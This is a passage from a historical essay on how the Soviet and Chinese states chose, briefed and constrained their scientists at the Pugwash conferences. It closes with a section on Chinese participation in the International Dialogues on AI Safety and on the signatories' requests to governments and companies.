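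The dialogue would then be unequal, because an argument that convinced scientists on both sides would put public pressure on only the Western government. When Jerome Wiesner decided that his government was wrong about missile defence, he attacked its policy in a magazine. A Soviet colleague who reached the same conclusion about his own government could tell his superiors, if he dared, but he could not appeal to the public.

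Finally, Sakharov turned to agreements between states, writing that full observance of the human rights obligations Moscow had accepted was "a condition for being able to trust the signature of the USSR".

Sakharov cannot have thought that agreements with a closed society were worthless, because he had promoted the 1963 test-ban treaty and supported SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could check from outside the other's territory that most of those treaties' terms were being met. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, provided for no routine inspections. Sakharov's argument is therefore strongest for promises that nobody can check. It also applies to a delegate's personal assurances, which are usually even harder to check than a treaty.

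Sakharov had some personal experience of such assurances. Soviet colleagues on trips abroad were telling Westerners that he opposed détente, had spoken against arms limitation and had let state secrets leak. He said all of this was false. He did not identify the colleagues as Pugwash delegates, and some of them may have believed what they read in the Soviet press.

### The charge from Congress

American politicians had complained about the Soviet delegates for much longer. In 1961 the staff of the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which had pursued Linus Pauling the year before, published an analysis of the Pugwash conferences in which they accused Moscow of using them for propaganda. In 1980 the House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were spreading propaganda at Pugwash.

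This was correct as a claim about what Moscow wanted. The party's directives for the Kitzbühel conference had openly called for propaganda. Communist governments also continued to use Pugwash statements. In August 1982 the main anniversary conference met in Warsaw and issued a declaration on behalf of Pugwash and 97 Nobel laureates. Eight days after the conference closed, the Polish government sent the text, Pugwash's *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982), to the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva and asked for it to be circulated as an official document. Poland was under martial law at the time, and its rulers probably welcomed the association with the laureates.

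Western newspapers noticed where the conference was held. In a letter that September, the Geneva office of Pugwash called the meeting "a bruising but necessary affair" and complained about a "malicious" article by the columnist Flora Lewis.

The congressional critics worried about the effect of Soviet speeches on Western listeners, while Sakharov worried that the Soviet speakers were not free. Either problem can occur without the other. A private discussion with no press and no final statement leaves little room for propaganda, but half the participants may still be following directives. And a state can make propaganda out of someone it does not control. In February 1987, two months after his release from exile, Sakharov made three speeches at a forum in Moscow. The Soviet press reported his attendance but left out his main points. He gave the speeches to the American magazine TIME, which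 presented them in *Of Arms and Reforms*.

The two complaints also suggest different remedies. Scientists who fear propaganda can stay home or refuse to sign joint statements. Sakharov wanted Pugwash to apply the same standards to both superpowers and to defend persecuted scientists. He also accepted boycotts, but as a way to help victims of repression.

Sakharov had some grounds to complain of unequal standards. When Canada refused visas to two Soviet scientists for the 1981 conference in Banff, the Pugwash Council prepared a statement. Around the same time, according to the Pugwash newsletter of January 1982, workshop participants discussed martial law in Poland and Sakharov's hunger strike in closed sessions and individual talks, outside the agenda. The comparison is a little unfair, since the visas affected who could attend Pugwash. Rotblat also says that Pugwash protested when Moscow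 exiled Sakharov.

### Rotblat's two answers

Rotblat gave his best-known reply to such criticism in a 1998 lecture. He said that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such.

Rotblat had given a less flattering account four years earlier. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994), he tells the sociologist Metta Spencer that many of the Soviet scientists were either officials like Topchiev and Millionshchikov, who "more or less presented the official view", or party members who followed the line. He says only a few were always independent, and names the physicists Artsimovich, Kapitsa and Igor Tamm, and the aircraft designer Tupolev.

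According to the 1998 account, only a few delegates pushed the party line, but according to the 1994 account, most did. We can reconcile the two if a genuine scientist could also present the official view, as Topchiev, a real chemist, clearly did. But this concedes a good deal to Sakharov. He complained that the delegates did not act independently, which could be true even if they were excellent scientists.

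Rotblat's examples also come mostly from an earlier period. Tamm, Tupolev and Artsimovich all died between 1971 and 1973, before Sakharov wrote either letter. Sakharov would surely have agreed about Tamm, his former teacher. Perhaps both men were right, and the delegations Sakharov criticised had lost the people Rotblat most admired.

Rotblat thought Moscow sent independent people because it wanted a channel for real debate and knew the West would not take Pugwash seriously if the Soviet delegates were all "party hacks". This is plausible, but a government mainly interested in propaganda would also have wanted impressive speakers.

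### Sincere and controlled

Rotblat also told Spencer a story about Vasilii Emelianov, the former head of the Soviet atomic energy committee. In 1973 Emelianov convened a Pugwash working group and signed its statement, but a KGB man who arrived late then made him withdraw his name. Rotblat thought Emelianov never got over the humiliation.

If Rotblat remembered this correctly, Emelianov was both sincere and controlled. He was a convinced communist, but a good argument could still change his mind. He put his name to the result, then obeyed the KGB man who arrived afterward. Whether a participant described him as a scientist or a functionary would have depended on whether they left before the KGB man arrived or saw only the final list of names.

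According to Rotblat, the pressure was usually about documents rather than discussion, because the Soviet authorities feared a text that openly contradicted their policy. Western participants should therefore have taken a statement signed by a whole Soviet delegation as good evidence of what Moscow would tolerate, and a remark at dinner as better evidence of what the speaker thought. But translation could distort a remark. Rabinowitch, who had grown up in St Petersburg, sometimes objected that Pavlichenko's English did not match what the Russian speaker had said.

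Rotblat believed that Millionshchikov had argued against missile defence to the generals in Moscow but defended it at Pugwash to collect answers to the generals' objections. "In Russia he took our position. In our meeting, he took their position!" Rotblat said. If so, Millionshchikov's speeches at Pugwash were insincere, but their purpose was honest. However, Rotblat was not in Moscow and inferred this from the questions Millionshchikov asked. He also misremembered dates, placing the 1964 meeting in India in 1965. The story does fit Millionshchikov's remark in 1967 that a Soviet leader would examine him like a student.

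We can't identify the functionaries by checking who agreed with the government, because Sakharov agreed with it on some important questions. He supported SALT II, and he wanted an international agreement against the first use of nuclear weapons, provided that conventional forces were in balance. Moscow announced its own no-first-use policy in June 1982. He also thought that people in the West exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power, much as the directives of 1958 had told delegates to say. He differed visibly from a functionary only when he added something inconvenient. At the Pugwash conference he finally attended, in 1989, he argued that reactors should be underground because an accident on the surface would be too dangerous. Not everyone there agreed with him.

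A rough calculation shows why one conversation is not enough to tell whether a Soviet delegate is speaking freely. Suppose a scientist who speaks freely disagrees with his government on one question in five, a functionary never does, and a Western listener initially thinks the two equally likely. If the delegate takes the official position on one question, the chance that he is speaking freely falls only from 50% to 44%, but if he does so on ten separate questions, it falls to about 10%.

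Regular participants like Rotblat were therefore better placed to judge than newcomers, but they could not tell from a delegate's constant agreement with the government whether he believed in its position or was afraid to dissent. The Soviet scientists Rotblat knew for decades were also a filtered group, because Moscow had chosen to keep sending them. He recalls that scientists who had spoken openly sometimes stopped coming, and he presumed that their openness was the reason.

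Better evidence comes from situations in which honesty was risky and there was no foreign audience to impress. We learn more about Kapitsa from his refusal to sign the 1973 statement in which a group of academicians publicly condemned Sakharov than from any speech he could have made at Pugwash.

Some of Sakharov's colleagues thought even the functionaries could be useful to him. In January 1983 they circulated a letter in Moscow on how foreigners could help him. They pointed out that the Academy's president, Aleksandrov, and its vice-president Velikhov had direct access to the government and could raise his case with the head of the KGB. Aleksandrov had been a delegate at the 1960 Pugwash conference, and Sakharov had addressed his *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences* (1980) to him. The colleagues warned visitors that speaking privately to an official was not enough, because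 the KGB would use their visits as evidence that the West had forgotten Sakharov. They recommended public appeals and threats to scientific cooperation instead, because they believed functionaries would pass on a message if ignoring it was likely to have consequences for them.

### What the participants said afterwards

After 1991, former Soviet delegates no longer had to please the party, but many had a new reason to misrepresent their past, because having secretly favored reform now made them look good. Their admissions of error therefore probably deserve more weight than their stories about how brave they were.

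Spencer reports that Georgii Arbatov, who directed the Academy's institute for the study of the United States, made such an admission. Relying on information from his own side, he had sometimes denied what Americans said at conferences, and later found that the Americans had generally been right about the numbers. Arbatov was apparently not lying, but his government had controlled him by controlling what he knew. Western listeners could have correctly judged from his manner that he was honest and still been misinformed about the number of missiles.

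Vitalii Goldanskii, of the Pugwash Council, gave Spencer a more flattering account. He recalled that a Canadian scientist, Eric Fawcett, had said at one of the Moscow forums of the Gorbachev years that Sakharov should be allowed to return, and said this remark prompted him to work for Sakharov's return. If so, an independent participant led a state-selected one to act at home. But we have only Goldanskii's word for this, and by then people wanted credit for having helped Sakharov.

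Others remained guarded. Spencer found the retired general Mikhail Milshtein abrupt and unwilling to tell her everything. Old habits of caution were reasonable, since private conversations had often been monitored. After Sakharov returned from Gorky, he tested his views on disarmament in conversations with American visitors, which the KGB translated into Russian.

The Russian Pugwash Committee still works under the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences. In recent years its chairman has been Aleksandr Dynkin, an economist and the president of IMEMO, the Academy's institute for international relations.

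## China's delegates at Pugwash, 1957–1991

The theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan was China's only participant at the first, second and fourth Pugwash conferences, and he led a Chinese delegation to Moscow in November 1960. After that, no Chinese scientist attended a Pugwash conference until July 1985, when Zhou, in his eighties, led a delegation to Brazil.

The Soviet leadership gave its delegates instructions and sometimes humiliated them, but it kept sending them, while the Chinese leadership stopped sending delegates. Zhou stayed friends with foreign scientists, and some of them spent years trying to bring him back, but neither they nor Zhou could end China's absence.

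### How officials chose and prepared Zhou

The historian Gordon Barrett describes in *Minding the Gap* how foreign-relations officials selected Zhou for the early conferences, prepared him, and debriefed him afterwards. Barrett's earlier article, *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, adds that senior Communist Party members helped to choose the scientists, shape their message and set their objectives. These members cared much more about a candidate's political suitability than about his scientific knowledge, according to a passage that the historian John Krige quotes in the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues.

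This was close to the Soviet procedure. Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* traces decisions about Pugwash through the party group in the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Foreign Ministry up to the premier, Zhou Enlai, who issued instructions for the Moscow conference. Pugwash invited the geologist Li Siguang in 1957, but like Kapitsa in the Soviet Union, he did not come. Li was in poor health, so the selection of Zhou Peiyuan may have been an ordinary substitution.

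Zhou did not join the Communist Party until 1959, whereas the Soviet delegate Topchiev was a member of long standing. Zhou also had no Chinese colleague at the meetings in 1957, 1958 or 1959 who could contradict his account, while the Soviet scientists had Pavlichenko with them. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), a chapter of Barrett's book, argues that policymakers expected scientists to act as agents of the state, but that scientists abroad had some freedom in how they dealt with foreigners and what they reported. We cannot say how much of this freedom Zhou used, because a delegate who used it skilfully would have kept it out of his reports.

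We know less about Chinese preparation than about Soviet preparation. For the Soviet side, Lüscher could compare the directives for a conference with the delegates' report on it. Barrett has used Chinese Foreign Ministry files, but he describes the available Chinese evidence as limited. The early sources contain more about the officials than about Zhou. For the years after 1964, Barrett relies heavily on the papers of the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, so we see Zhou mainly in letters to foreigners and in their notes of what he said, and we see less of the officials.

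### What Beijing wanted

According to Barrett's article, the Chinese delegates had orders to win over potentially sympathetic foreign scientists and to show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 their task may also have been to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. The United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, so a conference attended by Jerome Wiesner was a rare chance for contact. Zhou had some contact with him in Moscow, but it does not seem to have led to a lasting channel.

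Barrett also argues that China used Pugwash to "obscure China's nuclear ambitions". Zhou's name is on the first conference's statement (Pugwash spells it "Chou Pei Yuan"). China was secretly developing nuclear weapons during the years he attended, but it is unclear how much he knew about the project.

Krige finds Barrett's article too hostile to China and objects that Barrett assumes without evidence that other participants were fooled. This is a fair criticism, since an intention to deceive does not show that anyone was deceived. Physicists who had built bombs are unlikely to have taken a colleague's signature as proof that his government did not want the bomb.

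Krige also objects that Western participants had national strategies too and were not really independent. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer could rely on the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to represent West German interests at Pugwash. The Austrian physicist Hans Thirring represented his government at the International Atomic Energy Agency one day and attended Pugwash in a "personal" capacity the next. These examples show how close Western scientists could be to their governments. But the Chinese government kept all its scientists away from Pugwash for 25 years, and it is hard to imagine Adenauer doing the same to West German scientists.

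### Why China left

Chinese officials had turned against Pugwash before the delegation left for Moscow. Barrett cites an influential assessment of 2 September 1960 by the party group in China's national association of scientific societies. By then officials increasingly thought that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash, and that China could influence other international organisations more easily. On 10 October Zhou and Yu Guangyuan, who went to Moscow with him, wrote to the Foreign Affairs Office and other bodies supporting this view.

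Barrett doubts that the letter expressed Zhou's own opinion, because it suited the political mood in Beijing. Zhou's later efforts to restore contact make this doubt reasonable, although he could have changed his mind over the next two decades.

The Chinese delegation still went to Moscow because Beijing wanted to appear to be cooperating with the Soviet Union, but Chinese officials were already preparing to leave Pugwash. Zhou had come alone for years and now arrived with several colleagues, so a Western participant might easily have concluded that China was becoming more committed. Once the quarrel between the two communist powers became obvious, Chinese officials had little reason to keep up the pretense.

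The American members' break with Cyrus Eaton also damaged Pugwash's reputation in Beijing, where it was, Barrett remarks, "the wrong shade of 'red'". Chinese officials liked Eaton's politics, and he had fiercely attacked American policy towards China when he received the Lenin Peace Prize in July 1960. In August 1962 a Chinese official commenting on a letter from Rotblat to Zhou Enlai still cited the treatment of Eaton as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

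The effect of the Chinese bomb is harder to judge. Krige, summarizing Barrett's 2018 article, dates the end of Chinese participation to 1964 and gives China's first nuclear test that October as a major reason, because the test exposed the deception. But by then no Chinese scientist had attended a conference for almost four years. The secret project may have made officials wary of disarmament discussions in 1960, and the test may have given them another reason to stay away later. Having the bomb was not itself an obstacle, since American, Soviet and British scientists attended from countries that had it, as did the Chinese scientists who returned in 1985.

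China also remained interested in international science. A review of *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* notes that it held two scientific meetings in Beijing, in 1964 and 1966, mainly to attract participants from Asia, Oceania, Africa and Latin America. As the host, China could leave out the Soviet Union.

### Four seats, one decision

Pugwash continued to invite Chinese scientists. Its newsletter of July 1965 (Pugwash) announced a conference in Addis Ababa on science in developing countries, with about 70 participants. The committee planned to invite four people from China, as many as from Britain, but no one from China attended.

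Such a complete absence is unsurprising when a state decides for everyone, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose four British scientists decide separately whether to attend, and each is as likely to accept as to decline. The chance that all four stay away is 1 in 16. If one office decides for four Chinese scientists, also with even odds, the chance is 1 in 2. Over five conferences, with a fresh decision each time, the chance that no Briton ever attends is about one in a million, while the chance that no Chinese scientist does is 1 in 32. If the office instead decides once for all five conferences, the chance that no Chinese scientist attends is still 1 in 2.

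The organisers could not tell from the absence of the Chinese what Chinese physicists thought of the conference, and inviting more of them would not have helped. By contrast, if four British scientists all declined, the organisers could reasonably suspect that something was wrong with the conference.

The Soviet leadership had similar power over its own scientists but never used it to leave Pugwash altogether. It also had more to lose by leaving than China did, because the Continuing Committee had Soviet members but no Chinese ones.

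### Dorothy Hodgkin's plan for Ghana

Since official invitations were not working, some members of Pugwash tried an unofficial route through Hodgkin, who held no office in the organization at the time. She had won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using X-rays to work out the structures of molecules including penicillin and vitamin B12. She was on the political left, had visited China in 1959 with a British friendship association, and had attended her first Pugwash conference in 1962.

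Hodgkin also had friends in Ghana, where her husband worked for President Kwame Nkrumah's government and the university. Ghana was on good terms with China, and the Chinese ambassador, Huang Hua, was one of the most influential diplomats in the country. In early 1965 she approached him about Chinese participation in Pugwash, without success.

That April, Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at MIT, asked Hodgkin's advice about holding the next Pugwash conference in Ghana, where Chinese scientists might be willing to come. When the Continuing Committee chose Addis Ababa instead, Rich suggested a smaller meeting in Ghana focused on the Chinese scientists. Hodgkin put the idea to Huang, who advised her to discuss it with Nkrumah. Nkrumah liked it, and the Ghana Academy of Sciences was willing to host. Rich would accept any format as long as Chinese scientists came. With the committee's agreement,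 Hodgkin and Bernard Feld planned an informal meeting for early 1966 that would not use the name Pugwash.

In February 1966 a coup overthrew Nkrumah. The new military government distanced itself from China, and the Chinese embassy closed that November. Rich saw that Pugwash had lost one of its few ways to reach Chinese scientists.

The coup ended the plan, which would probably have failed anyway. Barrett points out that Chinese officials would have recognised the Pugwash scientists behind it, whatever its name. The Americans wanted to discuss China's new bomb and the war in Vietnam, where China supported the North. Beijing presented the bomb as a way to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and opposed negotiations for a non-proliferation treaty. It was unlikely to let its scientists discuss these subjects with Americans, Britons or Russians, even ones who criticised their own governments.

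Hodgkin had the offer of a venue from Nkrumah and the Ghana Academy and a promise from the Americans to attend, but no commitment from the Chinese. Huang was on friendly terms with her and could pass the idea to Beijing, but his response was non-committal.

### Official letters and a private conversation

The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, began in 1966 and soon cut most contact between Chinese and foreign scientists. Zhou suffered less than many academics, but radicals repeatedly attacked him for a 1972 article calling for reforms to research and universities. Hodgkin visited him in Beijing that year and became president of Pugwash in 1975.

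In December 1976 Martin Kaplan, the new secretary-general, asked Hodgkin for help because Zhou had not replied to an invitation to the 1977 Munich conference. She wrote Zhou a personal note but decided not to write to Huang, who had just become foreign minister, assuming that the two men were "old friends" and would discuss it. Barrett thinks she may not have realised that any foreign letter to Zhou, even a friendly one, became official business. Zhou replied that his work on education gave him "no possibility to go abroad this year". He blamed the damage done by the Gang of Four, the leading radicals, as he had in his articles for the Chinese press.

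Zhou could negotiate with foreigners when his government authorized him to, as in 1978, when he led the Chinese side in talks with the United States about educational exchanges. He had no such authority to deal with Pugwash.

In February 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam, after Vietnam had invaded China's ally Cambodia. Moisei Markov, the chairman of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, urged Pugwash to appeal to the Chinese government and wrote that the ideology of China's leaders "utterly contradicts" the movement's goals. Hodgkin, Feld and Kaplan did not want the Soviet Union to use them against China. They proposed instead a meeting in London between Zhou, Rotblat and scientists from Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union.

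The attempt failed within three months. Zhou insisted that Cambodians take part, and Pugwash agreed. The Vietnamese ambassador in Paris said Chinese troops must first leave Vietnam. Pugwash also suggested wider talks among Chinese, American, Soviet and British scientists, but on 25 May Zhou rejected the idea "lest they divert our attention" from Vietnam and Cambodia.

Seven weeks later, on 13 July, Zhou spoke quite differently in the canteen at CERN in Geneva. He was having lunch with a group that included Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist he had met at the first Pugwash conference. Kaplan arrived, apparently by chance, and Weisskopf introduced them. Zhou took Kaplan aside as if to explain that he was too busy to meet him, and they talked for less than eight minutes.

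According to Kaplan's notes, Zhou said a Chinese return would at present "cause great difficulties for the host country and Pugwash officers", but he thought China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. He thought meetings on a particular political issue were less likely to work, and suggested informal talks with Americans or Britons at physics conferences instead.

Kaplan wrote these notes for colleagues who wanted good news, and we have no record of the conversation from Zhou. Still, Zhou's pretence is a good reason to think he was speaking more freely than in his letters. If his government had told him to deliver this message, he would not have needed to hide the conversation from his companions. His advice was also sound, since China eventually returned at a large conference. But the return took six years, because Zhou had only told Kaplan what he thought his government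 might do and could not make it act.

After Chinese scientists did not come in 1980, Pugwash tried again for the 1981 conference in Banff. The Canadian group offered to pay for their hotels and meals and to help with travel. Kaplan reminded Zhou that he had attended the first two conferences in Canada, but again no Chinese scientists came.

### The return in 1985

Barrett gives several reasons why China returned to Pugwash in 1985. Relations with the Soviet Union had been improving since 1982, so Chinese scientists could expect a friendlier reception, and China was starting to take part in other arms control discussions. The government was also preparing for the United Nations' International Year of Peace in 1986 with a campaign to show its peaceful intentions. In June it set up the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, with Zhou as its first president. A month later he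 led the delegation to the Pugwash conference in Campinas, Brazil.

The delegation's two other members were Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had helped to develop China's hydrogen bomb, and Zhu Shanqing, who came from an association for international understanding with ties to the party's department for foreign relations. The Chinese embassy in Brazil sent an observer. Soviet delegations had long included the same mix of eminent scientists and people with official connections.

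Hodgkin welcomed Zhou from the platform, and Zhou gave a short speech for the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which the Chinese government had chosen to ignore in 1955. Speaking mostly about Chinese policy, he opposed biological weapons and weapons in space, repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and mentioned its plan to demobilise a million soldiers. Western participants learned what Beijing wanted them to hear, but little about Zhou's own opinions.

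Zhou's friendships probably made the return easier, but they do not explain its timing, because he had already known Hodgkin and Weisskopf for years when China ignored the invitations for 1980 and 1981. Chinese policy, by contrast, had clearly changed by 1985. Zhou was by then a senior political figure and may have argued for Pugwash inside the government, but we have no document in which he does so.

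The friendships became more useful once Beijing had decided to return. Pugwash offered Zhou a seat on its Council (formerly the Continuing Committee) and invited four Chinese participants to the next conference. When Pugwash received no direct reply about the seat, Kaplan asked Hodgkin, who was visiting China that autumn, to remind Zhou of both offers. This time the answer was yes, and Chinese scientists then attended regularly.

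They also gained a second channel to American scientists. Zuoyue Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) describes the arms control talks that the US National Academy of Sciences began with Chinese scientists in 1988. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky wanted a Chinese counterpart to the private discussions his committee had held with Soviet scientists, and Frank Press, the American academy's president, arranged it with Zhou Guangzhao, the president of the Chinese Academy.

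China hosted a Pugwash symposium on security in Asia and the Pacific in 1988, and in 1991 the annual conference met in Beijing. Zhou helped to organise the conference, two years before his death. The Chinese government had used the army to crush the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and it probably welcomed a gathering of eminent foreigners in the capital, as the Soviet leadership had in Moscow in 1960.

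## Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 four computer scientists convened a meeting about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Of the four, Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal, Stuart Russell in Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which scientists from China and the West talk for a few days and then sign a public statement.

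In their March 2024 statement, the participants cited the Cold War, when "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues directly with Pugwash, which it credits with influencing several treaties, including the 1963 test ban. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted one of the dialogues, so the magazine had some reason to choose a flattering comparison.

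No Soviet scientist signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, whereas two of the four founders of IDAIS worked at a Chinese university. This does not settle whether the Chinese participants speak for themselves.

### Five meetings

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance | 4 of 19 |
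| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves unaided, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research on checking safety claims | 11 of 31 |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safety tests before and after release, verifiable global red lines, and systems designed to be safe from the start | 15 of 32 |
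| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang among them |

The counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They are based on workplace, not citizenship, and the totals include the organisers' staff. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is listed without a post, but the table counts her with the Chinese signatories.

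FAR.AI, an American research organisation, ran the first meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. It was a FAR.AI project until it became an independent non-profit in 2025, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice, an Oxford University institute in London, and two Chinese bodies in Shanghai, one of which Yao heads.

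Much of the dialogues' known funding is American. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. It is unclear what the Chinese hosts paid for. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from an American think tank, recommends non-partisan funding so that nobody can see a dialogue as favouring or opposing either country. Pugwash learned this from its trouble with Cyrus Eaton. American foundations are less contentious than Eaton was, but a suspicious official in Beijing could still object to them.

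Attending a meeting and signing its statement were separate decisions. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting. The organisers name him as a prominent attendee but not as a signatory. Zhang took part in Venice but is also missing from the list of signatories. Both absences may have ordinary explanations, but they at least suggest that the organisers did not need everyone's signature. Such an arrangement would have been easier for Vasilii Emelianov in 1973.

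### Twelve requests from London

The London statement makes the most practical requests. Its signatories warned that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could before. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They set out twelve priorities, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in English and Chinese. We can sort them by who would have to act.

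| Who would mainly have to act | Requests |
|---|---|
| Governments (8) | Protect critical infrastructure; build the capacity to test AI systems for cyberattack skills; set legal thresholds for testing and delayed release; share information about threats; invest in long-term resilience; build the capacity to test systems for help with biological misuse; make screening of DNA orders mandatory; invest in defences against biological attack |
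| Companies (3) | Control access to the systems most capable of cyberattacks; strengthen safeguards against biological misuse; check the identity of users of closed models and monitor what they do |
| Signatories, in part (1) | Improve methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data |

Some requests belong in more than one row. For instance, governments and developers would have to agree on the thresholds. Academic signatories could start on only the last request without permission, by developing and testing filters and publishing the code. But a company would still have to use the filters when it trained a large model.

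The signatories therefore made no commitment on most of what they wanted. They offered a personal judgement and hoped that somebody would pass it on. The same was true of the Venice statement. A catalogue entry for that statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), classes it as a document that applies primarily to government.

The Chinese signatories were better placed than the others to act on requests to companies, because a few of them could do more than make recommendations. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing red lines, as did the head of research at ByteDance. Zhang could in principle order his company to respect the red lines, though his signature did not commit him to do so. The only employee of a leading American AI developer on the first four lists of signatories is Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic,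 who signed in Venice and Shanghai and did not have the authority to commit his company.

### Four participants with several jobs

Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He made his career at American universities before moving in 2004 to Tsinghua, where he is now dean of an institute and the College of AI. He signed all five statements. His public remarks at the dialogues have been fairly general. At Ditchley, for example, he stressed that scientists should "work together as a global community", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

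Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and then founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. At Ditchley he called on governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research. He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for people who are not Chinese citizens, so it would be a mistake to assume from his name that he spoke for China.

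Xue Lan studies public policy, and his position is closer to government. He is dean of two Tsinghua institutions, Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance. From 2019 he chaired an expert committee that the science ministry set up to advise on AI governance. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

Zeng Yi, who sat on the same committee, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. He has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and he signed the first three statements.

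Xue and Zeng spoke at a meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that all four speakers thought humans could plausibly lose control of advanced AI, and that current assessments might understate the danger. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and monitoring.

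He also described Chinese regulation as quick to adapt and based on cooperation between government and industry. The summary contains no criticism of it, but Xue's own institute wrote the summary, and an institute is unlikely to publish complaints about the government on its news page. Xue may have been more critical in person, or he may approve of a system he helped to design.

A person with an advisory post can be more useful in a dialogue because he knows what officials worry about and can reach them. He also has more to lose by embarrassing officials. The same is true in the West, where Wiesner went from Pugwash to the White House. Officials from outside China also take part in IDAIS. A serving Singaporean official signed in Venice, and the acting head of an OECD technology division signed at Ditchley. With such advisers and officials taking part, some conversations are closer to Track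 1.5 than to Track II.

### Did anyone brief them?

No known public record shows a Chinese party or government office approving, briefing or debriefing an IDAIS participant. The organisers name the convenors, partners and signatories, but it is unclear how they choose whom to invite or whether Chinese institutions propose some of the invitees.

This absence is weak evidence that nobody gave instructions. The Americans at Lac Beauport in 1958 had not seen the Soviet directives, and historians read them only decades later. If similar directives existed for the Shanghai meeting in 2025, we should not expect to have seen them yet.

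Inferring instructions from where someone works would be just as wrong. Chinese universities are overwhelmingly state institutions with Communist Party committees, so working at one does not show which professors a ministry has briefed before an international dialogue. Two signatories in Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for a research academy under the industry ministry. A foreign colleague could sensibly ask whether they were speaking for the ministry, but should not assume the answer.

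The organisers deal with some participants directly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a visit by Fynn Heide, the head of the Safe AI Forum, to Yao's college in March 2026, a month before the London meeting. A Western organiser of Pugwash could hardly have visited Topchiev's office a month before the Baden meeting and had the Soviet Academy publicise the visit.

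More is known about how the results reached Chinese officials. In Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, the scientists agreed on a statement and then presented it in person to senior officials and company executives. *Special Edition*, from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, also discussed the subject with officials in private.

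Chinese officials could hear Hinton make his own argument and ask him about it, which is a better way to reach officials than Pugwash usually had. In 1959 the Central Committee received Szilard's paper under a hostile covering letter from Topchiev. But foreigners see only the meeting, not what the officials write afterwards. The organisers reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the 2024 statement, but most officials would be polite to famous scientists, and an organisation that depends on grants has a strong incentive to report a warm reception.

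### Permission to travel

China's government restricts foreign travel by some of its AI specialists, and the restrictions have tightened quickly. In 2025, the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without banning such trips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, May 2026). Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval.

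Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that by May 2026 selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad. They included founders, researchers and executives, and officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and the number of people the rule covers is unclear.

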